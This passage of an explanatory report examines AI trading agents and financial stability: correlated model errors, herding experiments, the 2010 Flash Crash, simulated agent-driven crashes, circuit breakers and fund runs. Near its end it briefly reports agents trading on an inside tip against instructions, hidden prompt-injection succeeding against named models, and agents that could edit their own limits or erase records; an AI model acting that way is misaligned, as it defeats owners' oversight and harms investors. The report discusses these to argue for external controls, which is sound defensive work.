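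These requirements would suit an agent's records because they guard against later tampering. Without them, an agent that can rewrite its own memory file could remove the inside tip that led to a trade, either deliberately or while tidying the file. But Ren and colleagues conclude that the rule leaves open whether a broker must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved documents, memory changes and reasoning as records. The rule governs the firm's books, and regulators wrote it before trading programs produced anything like written reasoning.

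There are reasonable arguments on both sides. An employee's typed instruction to an agent looks much like a business communication, and the rule would plainly cover the same words in an email to a human trader, but a memory file that only software writes and reads looks more like the intermediate calculations of an older algorithm. A broker that wants to be safe can keep everything at little cost. If each decision involves 120 kilobytes of text, 1,000 decisions a day come to about 30 gigabytes in a year of trading, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

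The rule binds brokers but not their customers, which leaves a gap in the consumer market. When customers connect their own agents to Robinhood, the broker receives the orders, but the prompts, memory and reasoning stay on the customer's computer or with the company that supplies the agent. That company may delete them after a few weeks, and the customer may never have saved a copy. When an agent is built into a broker's own app, the broker or its suppliers handle that text as well as the orders. If the SEC decides that prompts and memory are records, it could most easily require a broker to produce the reasoning of these built-in agents.

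## When many agents make the same decision

A complete record can show why one agent sold a stock, but the danger to other investors depends on how many agents sold it at the same time. An agent that misreads a headline and sells $1,700 of a customer's Velmora shares hurts only that customer. But if thousands of agents make the same mistake, the price may fall far enough to hurt people who have never used an agent.

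### Herding, correlated behaviour and collusion

Suppose ten agents sell Velmora within a minute. One explanation is herding, in which agents copy other traders instead of following their own information. The second agent sells because it saw the first one sell, the third because it saw the first two, and so on.

Another explanation is correlated behaviour. All ten agents may run on the same model and read the same headline, so they reach the same answer without any information about one another. Neither explanation involves collusion, in which competitors cooperate to keep profits high.

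The remedies also differ. Hiding recent trades from the agents would stop them from herding, but ten agents with the same model and headline would still sell. A ban on agreements between competitors would not help either, because these agents have no agreement.

### The argument that agents threaten stability

The case for worrying about similar agents rests on four premises:

1. Many agents rely on a few models and news sources.
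2. This makes their orders alike.
3. What the orders have in common is sometimes wrong.
4. The market cannot absorb so many similar orders without a damaging change in price.

The argument needs all four premises. If the agents' shared judgement were always right, for instance, their similarity would only move prices to the correct level faster. Experiments with LLMs can test every premise except the one about what a market can absorb, which depends more on liquidity and leverage than on the models.

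Evidence that agents rely on a few models is indirect. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT received 77% of the traffic to the 60 leading generative AI tools in April 2025. If each tool's share of traffic matches its share of users, there is about a 59% chance that two users picked at random both use ChatGPT. The paper also cites surveys in which more than 40% of retail investors (individuals who trade their own money) used generative AI tools for investment decisions.

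Those figures cover uses such as homework and recipes as well as trading, and they date from before Robinhood let customers' agents trade. A programmer who builds an agent can also choose from dozens of models. A broker's own app offers fewer, and the Robinhood demonstration included three models from two companies. The assumption that agents share the same news is easier to accept, because most of them read public headlines and many outlets repeat a single report.

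### Why similar errors do not cancel out

A large group of agents is safer than a single agent when their errors are independent, because one agent's mistaken purchase offsets another's mistaken sale. Shared errors do not offset each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference sharing errors makes.

Each agent's order can be split into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the share's price and its true value, and the other is everything left over, which we will call the agent's error for now. The error averages zero, and its variance, σ², measures how large it typically is. The correlation between two agents' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

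The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. With N agents there are N(N − 1) such pairs, each with a covariance of ρσ², so the total error has a variance of Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ². The average error is the total divided by N, which divides the variance by N²:

Variance of the average error = σ²/N + (N − 1)ρσ²/N = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more agents join, the term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but adding agents does not reduce ρσ² because it does not contain N.

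Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table applies the formula to groups of different sizes.

| Number of agents | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the measured correlation | Independent agents that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 | 1.4 |
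| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 | 2.1 |

A thousand agents therefore diversify about as well as two independent ones. A million would do no better, because the number in the last column can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2.1. The same formula explains why Zhang's three models were equivalent to barely more than one independent forecaster.

The figure for a thousand agents is an extrapolation, since Ross and colleagues checked the curve only for groups of two to eight models. They also averaged five answers from each model, which removed much of the variation between runs. A live agent usually acts on one answer, so its errors would vary more, and a thousand live agents might be equivalent to four or five independent ones instead of two. The floor would stay at 0.010, however, because independent noise doesn't add to the error the agents share.

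### How alike the models are

The 0.48 comes from an experiment in which Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers removed the part of its orders that the price gap explained, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

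More capable models behaved more alike. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general tests unrelated to finance. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 47.5% of the variation in similarity between pairs using one test and 58.0% using the other. Sharing a company made no significant difference, so they argue that using models from more companies would not remove the main source of similarity.

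The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than the count of 21 pairs suggests. Each model appears in six pairs, so one erratic model would lower six correlations at once, but the reported p-value of about 0.001 treats the pairs as separate observations. The evidence on companies is even weaker. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs in which both models come from the same company, which is too few to show that the company doesn't matter.

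A higher correlation also does not necessarily mean a higher floor, because the floor is ρσ² and a more capable model may have a smaller variance, σ². If better models raise the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 but halve the variance from 0.030 to 0.015, the floor falls from 0.009 to 0.0075. A weak model's erratic answers also reduce its correlation with other models, even if its shared bias is just as large, so part of the trend may reflect steadier answers from better models.

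The most important limit, which Ross and colleagues acknowledge, is that the shared leftover behaviour may not all be error. They removed only the response to the price gap, so the leftover part includes responses to trends and analysts' views. If all seven models buy after analysts become more optimistic, the calculation counts this as shared leftover behaviour, although it may be a sensible response to news. The 0.010 is therefore better evidence that the models respond alike than that they make the same errors.

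### When the shared answer is right or wrong

Ross and colleagues next tested how this similarity affects prices. They simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single stock. The stock's true value began at $100, rose to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Some traders were LLM agents, all using the same model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The average order in each round moved the price.

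The more LLM agents the market contained, the more closely the price followed the true value. With only LLM agents, the average gap between the two was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap. The agents' similar behaviour helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

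This test was easy because the agents received an estimate of the true value, which nobody supplies in a real market, and replaced traders who were acting at random.

In the last experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed and general, prices still followed the true value better than with random traders alone. When all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high, having more LLM agents made prices less accurate. In a market of only LLM agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's.

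The size of this effect is weak evidence about real markets, because the commentary told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. If they had all obeyed, the price would have settled 20% to 30% below the true value. The experiment also had only three runs for each condition, and it included no trader who knew the shares were underpriced and could profit by buying them. The experiment does show that adding agents cannot correct an error that all of them share. Random traders' mistakes partly cancelled out, while each additional LLM agent pushed the price further in the wrong direction.

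No one knows how often agents share a serious error outside such a test. The hoaxes of 2000 and 2013 and the tests with fake headlines show only that this can happen.

### Agents that ignore the crowd

A Federal Reserve experiment seems at first to contradict this concern. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) repeated a 2009 study of herding but replaced its traders, 32 finance professionals in London, with four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

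The experiment uses an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 and starts at a price of 50. Each trader can see all earlier trades and receives a private signal that is correct 70% of the time. Before learning the signal, the trader says what it would do if the signal were good and what it would do if it were bad. One trader then acts, the price adjusts, and the next round begins.

In one version, the price adjusts fully to the information in each trade, so traders do best by following their own signals. In the other, the price adjusts slowly because the market maker, who sets it, doubts that any trader has real information. Earlier trades then contain information that the price does not yet reflect, so copying them can be most profitable.

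| Behaviour | Price adjusts fully: people | Price adjusts fully: LLMs | Price adjusts slowly: people | Price adjusts slowly: LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Makes the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |

The LLMs never herded in either version. When they ignored their signals and traded anyway, they traded against the crowd. But the 61% is an average across very different models. Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro each did so less than 40% of the time, which is less often than the professionals. These two models often chose not to trade on one of the signals.

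Ignoring the crowd was sometimes a mistake. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 used only the signal's 70% accuracy to calculate that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. The correct values, including the information from earlier trades, were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. When the price adjusted slowly, herding would have been the best choice in 37% of the LLMs' decisions, but they didn't herd in any of those cases.

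When Hansen and Lee told the models exactly when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore bring herding back, although real markets don't come with such precise instructions. The models in *Fin-Bias* shifted towards analysts' ratings, which is closer to copying. Ren and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested which tendency dominates in live markets. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has tested whether agents follow the crowd more when markets are under stress.

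Distinguishing herding from correlated behaviour largely resolves the conflict with Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal, so agents that followed their information behaved differently from one another. Suppose ten agents ignore the crowd and each relies on an independent signal that is wrong 30% of the time. All ten will be wrong about six times in a million. If they still ignore the crowd but all rely on one model's reading of one headline, with the same error rate, all ten will be wrong 30% of the time.

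Hansen and Lee note that investors who use AI to interpret news may end up with more similar signals, which would make their trades more alike.

Another of their tests shows how agents can make the same error without copying each other. They changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and the instructions explained this clearly. Claude 3.5 still made the wrong trade every time, buying on bad news and selling on good. Any number of agents using that model would have made the same mistake in that test. Claude 3.7 was unaffected, so newer models may avoid this particular error.

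### How much the instructions matter

Agents that share a model can trade differently, because their owners can give them different instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market and used short prompts to make LLMs act as value investors, trend-followers, market makers and other kinds of trader. The agents kept to their assigned strategies even when they lost money. Value investors bought when a share's price was below its value and sold when it was above, while trend-followers paid more attention to recent prices.

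This is the best argument against assuming that a few models must produce similar orders, but it holds only if customers write different instructions. Two people who ask an agent to "grow my savings safely", or who keep a broker's default settings, add little variety. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might respond alike to certain market conditions and worsen instability.

Prompts can also create herding. In one five-round simulation, Lopez-Lira let nine agents exchange messages about a share worth $28. Two "influencers" called it cheap, and four agents instructed to follow others repeated the claim and bought. The price reached $30.80, 10% above the share's value, while value investors sold. The influencers then called the share expensive, the followers switched to that view, and the price fell. This shows that agents will herd if their instructions encourage it, but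 not that they would otherwise.

Other market simulations gave mixed results on whether LLM traders cause bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that LLM traders usually kept prices near the true value in an experiment where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports human-like habits that together produce familiar market patterns. Ren and colleagues describe TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread between agents and produced bubbles.

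In the study with stable prices, the LLM traders ended with more similar portfolio values than people did, which suggests their strategies varied less. This is a concern because the stable prices may have depended on the agents' shared strategy being suitable for that calm, simulated market.

### What happened when ChatGPT went down

The evidence from real trading is about people who consult ChatGPT, not agents that trade alone. If ChatGPT makes investors' decisions more alike, their trades should become less alike when it stops working. Xiaoxue He tested this by comparing trading in 2,340 stocks during 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days. The outages occurred in 2023 and 2024, overlapped American trading hours and lasted between 16 and 390 minutes.

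Retail trading volume was 5.6% lower during the outages, which suggests that some investors relied on ChatGPT to trade. Measures of disagreement among investors rose. Stocks also moved together less. One common factor could explain 11.4% of their five-minute price movements, down from 17.0%. Company-specific volatility fell by 12.1%, while market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%.

Earlier work found a similar dependence on ChatGPT. Singapore Management University describes a study by Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue in which trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower during eight ChatGPT outages in 2023. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that retail trades began to follow AI-generated sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release and stopped following it during outages.

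The researchers disagree about whether this influence is harmful. Cheng, Lin and Zhao conclude that ChatGPT helps investors trade on real information. Xiaoxue He finds signs of overreaction in retail selling. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to keep falling for about 15 minutes after heavy retail selling, but recovered within three to five days. The recovery was weaker after selling during outages. This suggests that the sellers' shared view was partly wrong. However, the difference between outages and normal periods is only weakly significant, and buying showed no clear similar pattern.

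The 27.5% figure should be treated with caution, because it would be surprising if a 5.6% drop in retail trading, which is only part of all trading, calmed the whole market that much. Market-wide movements affect all 2,340 stocks at once, so the 21 outages provide far fewer independent observations than the study's 1.6 million data points. Some outages may also have happened to fall on quiet days. The study does control for the hour of the day, and its result for trading volume still holds without the days that had major economic announcements.

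The study also lacks records of individual accounts and of what investors asked ChatGPT, so it cannot link specific answers to specific trades. Some investors probably switched to other AI tools during the outages, which would make the measured effects smaller than the true ones. Agents that trade on their own could show stronger effects, because no person decides whether to follow the model's advice.

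### Measuring similarity in live orders

The studies support the premise that shared models and news make agents' decisions more alike, although LLMs copy other traders less than people do. Different instructions can reduce the similarity, but nobody knows by how much among real customers. Laboratory tests also support the premise that agents share errors, as do the price recoveries in the outage study, though more weakly. The size of those errors in live agent trading is unknown.

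Two existing measures could help, but Ren and colleagues found no study that applied either to live agent trading. The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure shows whether traders end up on the same side of a stock more often than chance would explain. Suppose half of all agents' trades on a given day are purchases, but 80 of the 100 agents that trade Velmora buy it. That is 30 percentage points above the overall rate. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 4 points on average, so the measure is about 26 points.

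Economists use this as a measure of herding, but it cannot show why the agents acted alike. The score would be the same whether they had copied each other, shared a faulty model or read a true headline about the electric bus order. The other measure, the correlation between agents' positions, is more useful because it can supply the ρ in the formula. It also fails to separate good reasons for acting alike from bad ones, so it needs two further comparisons.

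A broker could compare pairs of accounts that use the same model with pairs that use different models. It would take each account's daily net purchases of a stock, subtract the average for customers who trade without agents, and calculate the correlation for each kind of pair. Subtracting the human average matters because people also read the same news and make the same mistakes. In Ross and colleagues' market, the random traders' errors were independent by design, so the LLM agents looked worse than they would beside real people.

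Researchers can also compare prices just after the agents' shared trades with prices some days later. The agents probably shared an error if prices usually return to their level before the trades, and correct information if the change lasts. The order of the trades would help identify herding, since agents that copy others must trade after them, while agents with a common model can trade at the same time.

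Even a low correlation between agents' errors could limit diversification. If the 150,000 Robinhood customers with agentic accounts in September each ran one agent of equal size, and the agents' errors had a correlation of only 0.01, those errors would average out only as much as those of about 100 independent agents. With a correlation of 0.48, the equivalent number would be about two. A broker that supplies the agents in its own app can match each order to a model and calculate this equivalent number. If customers use outside agents, the broker may not know which model produced an order.

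## How simultaneous selling becomes a crash

Whether a shared mistake causes a crash depends largely on how many shares buyers will take in the minutes when the orders arrive. Suppose 7,500 accounts, equal to 5% of the Robinhood customers who had agents in September, each sell $2,000 of Velmora Motors after the same false headline. About $50 million of Velmora shares change hands on a normal day, so the agents' $15 million is 30% of a day's trading. The same sales spread evenly over a week would add 6% to daily volume, and few people would notice.

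American exchanges are open for 390 minutes a day, so $50 million a day is about $128,000 a minute. If all the agents sell within one minute, buyers have to absorb almost two hours of normal trading.

### How a fall feeds on itself

The first sell orders use up the best bids in the order book, so later ones are filled at lower and lower prices. Bargain hunters would eventually stop the fall, but they need time to find out whether the shares are cheap or the sellers know something they don't.

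Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, react faster but often make the fall worse. A market maker that keeps buying in a falling market accumulates shares that are losing value, so it lowers its bids, offers to buy fewer shares or stops quoting. Each further sale then moves the price more than the last.

The lower price then leads to sales by people who never saw the headline. Some have placed stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Others bought with borrowed money, and their brokers sell the shares to recover the loan. Some trading agents also treat a falling price as a reason to sell.

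Suppose each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further k%. An initial fall of 2% leads to a second fall of 2k%, a third of 2k²% and so on, for a total of 2%/(1 − k). If k is 0.5, the total is 4%, and if k is 0.8, it is 10%. If k is 1 or more, the fall continues until the sellers run out of shares or new buyers arrive. During a crash, k rises because market makers withdraw, so a market that has absorbed many shocks may crash after one that is only slightly larger.

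### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published a joint report on the crash that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the report.

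Prices were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, but this time the program finished in 20 minutes.

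High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although more than a third of that volume came from high-frequency traders, who did not intend to keep what they bought.

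By 2:45 p.m., the waiting buy orders for E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price fell by 1.7% in 15 seconds, which brought the total drop to more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

Many individual stocks kept falling. The sudden drop had triggered automatic pauses in the trading systems of many firms that normally bought and sold them. Each firm had good reasons to stop, such as checking whether its price data were wrong. But because many stopped together, there were almost no buyers for customers' market and stop-loss orders. Some shares sold for a penny because the only bids left were placeholders nobody had expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at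 least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

The firms' pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept coming, but the exchange's pause stopped both buyers and sellers, which gave buyers time to return.

### What researchers still dispute about 2010

CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the report's emphasis on one fund. It argued that its markets had worked properly and counted 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day, of which the fund's 75,000 were only 1.3%. However, a day's volume is a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb in a few minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, and the fund alone sold 35,000.

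*The Flash Crash: The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market*, a study of detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded as they had on the three previous days. But they usually held very few contracts, so they could not absorb a large sale for long.

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen point to the traders who normally keep prices equal across exchanges by buying where a stock is cheaper and selling where it is more expensive. When these traders stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers on one exchange. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges had drifted apart just before the crash, and the stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

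The last dispute concerns Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. The CFTC (2016) announced that he had admitted manipulating the E-mini market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. According to Hedgeweek, a court order found that his fake sell orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders waiting in the book that day and contributed to the imbalance. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began.

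FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* objects that Sarao placed fake orders like these thousands of times without causing a crash. This shows that the fake orders were not enough by themselves, but they may still have mattered in a market that was already short of buyers.

### A simulated market of LLM agents

LLM agents could start such a fall or deepen one that others started. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested both possibilities with the three models that had sold everything in response to the fake Emulex press release.

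The first step was to measure how the models trade. Each model received 108 descriptions of a market, and saw each one three times. The descriptions differed in the stock, the price change over the last five minutes, and whether the agent had just bought its 300 shares or was already losing 3% on them. Half included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

After reading that report, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash sold every time and gpt-5.6-luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded, and DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation but often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares.

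Luna was also more sceptical of two other hoaxes, the 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when the tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when the tweet said "the President" instead. It had apparently remembered the hoax rather than judged whether the report was plausible.

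Wang and Saxena then used these measured decisions to drive agents in a simulated market for one stock, worth $100 a share. The agents each held 300 shares and decided every four minutes, though not all at the same moment. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Each sale lowered the price, by up to five times as much when the market was volatile.

A fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash. After the fake headline, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. In a smaller check, Luna made each decision live, based on prices that its own sales had already moved. The market crashed in all five runs with 400 agents.

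The table shows the average largest fall with 400 agents. In the second and third columns, a large seller starts the fall, and there is no false news.

| Agents in the market | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares in ten minutes | Sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
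| 400 using Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

Much of the price fall after the headline came from how quickly the agents sold. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares, the same number as the large seller in the second column, whose sales lowered the price by only 2.6%. That seller sold 200 shares a second, and the other traders would buy at that rate once the price was $2.50 below its true value. The headline reached about 93% of the agents, and if they all sold within four minutes, they would sell about 467 shares a second. The other traders would buy at that rate only once the price was about $5.80 below its true value. The rest of the 9.6% fall probably came from orders that happened to arrive within the same few seconds.

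The last column shows a shock about as large as the one in 2010. Only DeepSeek made the fall deeper, to 17.3%, because it often sold when the price fell. When DeepSeek's agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%. Faster models would therefore make this problem worse.

Stop-loss orders had an even larger effect. When Wang and Saxena made every agent sell automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past a 3% loss, as in the formula above when k is at least 1.

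### How far the result depends on its assumptions

It takes fewer agents to cause a crash when each sells its whole position in one order. When each agent split its sale into four orders over four minutes, 200 agents no longer crashed the market after the headline, but 400 still did in every run. Giving agents different instructions also raised the number needed. With five kinds of investor in the market, including value investors and savers who rarely trade, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4% of runs, but 400 did in every run.

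Timing mattered more. Real agents do not all make decisions every four minutes. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. The finding that 400 agents crash the market in every run therefore applies to agents that act within the same few minutes.

The simulated stock is also thinly traded. Wang and Saxena found that the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to depth in markets two to ten times deeper. They found that 1,500 agents were enough in a market five times deeper, and point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts.

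That comparison overstates how easily a crash could happen, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood held about $1,700 in the autumn. The 1,500 agents would own $45 million of shares, or about 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts. The 400 agents in the thinly traded stock hold $12 million, as much as 7,000 average accounts would hold if they put all their money into it. Customers' agents are unlikely to concentrate that much money in one stock today, except perhaps in a small company that has become popular on social media. The risk would grow with larger accounts or more leverage.

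Other assumptions make the simulated market safer than a real one. Its bargain hunters keep buying however fast the price falls, while many buyers left the market in the 2010 flash crash. The simulation also has only one stock, so it can't show how losses on one stock force investors to sell others. On the other hand, nobody in the simulation corrects the false headline, whereas a real company might deny it within minutes.

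### What circuit breakers can stop

After 2010, American regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks. The current system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, stops a stock from trading outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band normally extends 5% above and below that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

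Separate circuit breakers halt the whole stock market. Until 3:25 p.m., a fall in the S&P 500 to 7% below the previous day's close stops all trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it again. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020 but not during the Flash Crash. A fall in Velmora's shares alone would not trigger one. If a company makes up 0.1% of the index, a 10% fall in its shares lowers the index by only 0.01%.

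Wang and Saxena added Limit Up-Limit Down to their market, and the fake headline did not trigger a trading pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the price band fell along with the price. Suppose a stock falls steadily from $100 to $93 in four minutes. Its five-minute average is then $97.20, and the price is still above the band's lower edge, which is 5% below the average at $92.34. If the same fall happened in a few seconds, the price would hit the lower edge at about $95.

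A real pause might be even less likely, because the simulation used the 5% band for large companies, while smaller companies, which are more often thinly traded, normally have a 10% band. Limit Up-Limit Down did help against the largest shock, when the price fell fast enough to trigger an average of two pauses per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

Halts can also cause harm, because investors who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall in a main index and closed the market after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on its first day. Three days later, it closed the market again after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

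Another objection is that a halt keeps people from selling when the bad news is true. This matters most to investors who need cash that day. Others may do better by waiting than by selling into a panic. When Wang and Saxena simulated true news that lowered the share's value by 8%, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and the agents' owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares.

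A halt also works only if it changes what traders do afterwards. Human traders can use five minutes to phone the company or look for a denial. An agent that rereads the same headline may make the same forecast, and its order will be waiting when trading resumes.

### Runs on investment funds

Similar agents can also cause a run on a fund, even if nobody sells a share on an exchange. Suppose 100 investors each have $1 million in a fund that owns $100 million of bonds, and the fund has to accept a 10% discount to sell bonds quickly. If 40 investors withdraw their money at full value, the fund must sell $44.4 million of bonds to pay them, which leaves the other 60 with about $926,000 each. If 80 withdraw, the other 20 are left with about $556,000 each. An investor who expects the others to leave therefore has a reason to leave first. The fund's hurried sales also lower the price of those bonds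 for everyone else who owns them.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a May 2026 European Central Bank research bulletin by Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti, compares how two kinds of AI investor behave in a simplified game of this type. One kind uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates from experience how much each action will earn. The other is an LLM given a description of the situation.

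The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was sound enough to survive if everyone left. Withdrawing always paid a small amount, while staying usually paid more but occasionally paid nothing because the fund defaulted. Each default lowered an investor's estimate of what staying was worth, so it stayed less often and had fewer chances to correct that estimate. The trading programs that became too cautious in noisy markets made a similar error, but their caution raised their joint profits, while withdrawing left all the fund investors worse off.

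The LLM investors never withdrew from a sound fund. When the fund was neither clearly sound nor clearly doomed, some withdrew and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Under economic theory, either everyone stays or everyone leaves in that situation, because each investor does best by matching the others. Nothing in the prompt indicated which outcome to expect, so the LLMs' guesses differed.

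When each LLM received its own imprecise information about the fund, their expectations became more alike and they tended to take the same action. Each LLM could also use its signal to guess what the others would do. Private information had the opposite effect in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment, where agents that followed separate signals made different trades.

LLM investors look safer than Q-learning investors here because they do not all withdraw from a sound fund. But their unpredictability makes it hard for a manager to know how much cash to keep for withdrawals. The results come from a game with a few simple choices, and real investors' agents would also have news and the fund's price history.

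The researchers suggest that circuit breakers may help limit withdrawals in a crisis. The fund itself would have to delay or limit withdrawals. An ordinary exchange halt would not be enough, because investors could still ask for their money while the fund could not sell its halted shares to pay them.

### Proposals for market-wide limits on AI agents

In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at an ECB forum on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden raised the possibility of limits on AI agents. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on simulations to find which design features lead agents to herd.

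Breeden said that this work could also examine three remedies. Markets might need to become more resilient, or developers might build public goals into agents' objectives. A guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) notes that Breeden proposed no specific rules.

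The speech was consistent with what Hall had told Parliament in October 2025, when the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden considered AI-assisted cyberattacks the most immediate danger to financial stability.

A halt for AI agents alone would be difficult to carry out because an exchange would have to know which orders came from agents. It could also remove buyers. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, Gemini's agents bought some of the shares that others were selling, and a ban on all agents would have stopped those purchases. The firms that stopped buying in 2010 did similar damage. A halt for everyone avoids both problems, but it stops human investors who might recognise a false headline and buy.

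## Limits enforced outside the model

An exchange would struggle to halt AI agents alone, but an agent's owner or broker can block its orders before they reach any exchange. A limit is more reliable when a separate program enforces it than when it is only written in the prompt. If a customer writes "never put more than 2% of the account into a new position" in the prompt, the model will usually comply, but it can still place a larger order. A program that checks every order against the same rule will block an order for 3%, whatever the model has read or concluded.

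Models sometimes break the rules in their prompts. GPT-4 occasionally traded on the inside tip even under the strongest instruction against it. Outsiders can also hide instructions in the content an agent reads. Wang and Saxena cite a test of agents on general tasks in which such instructions succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt rule that fails one time in ten may still be useful, but it is not enough to protect an account on its own.

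A limit is outside the model only if the agent cannot change it and does not supply the figures used to check it. An agent that can run code on the machine where the limit is stored might edit the limit. The check should take holdings and prices from the broker, since the agent's own record may be false, as in *TradeTrap*.

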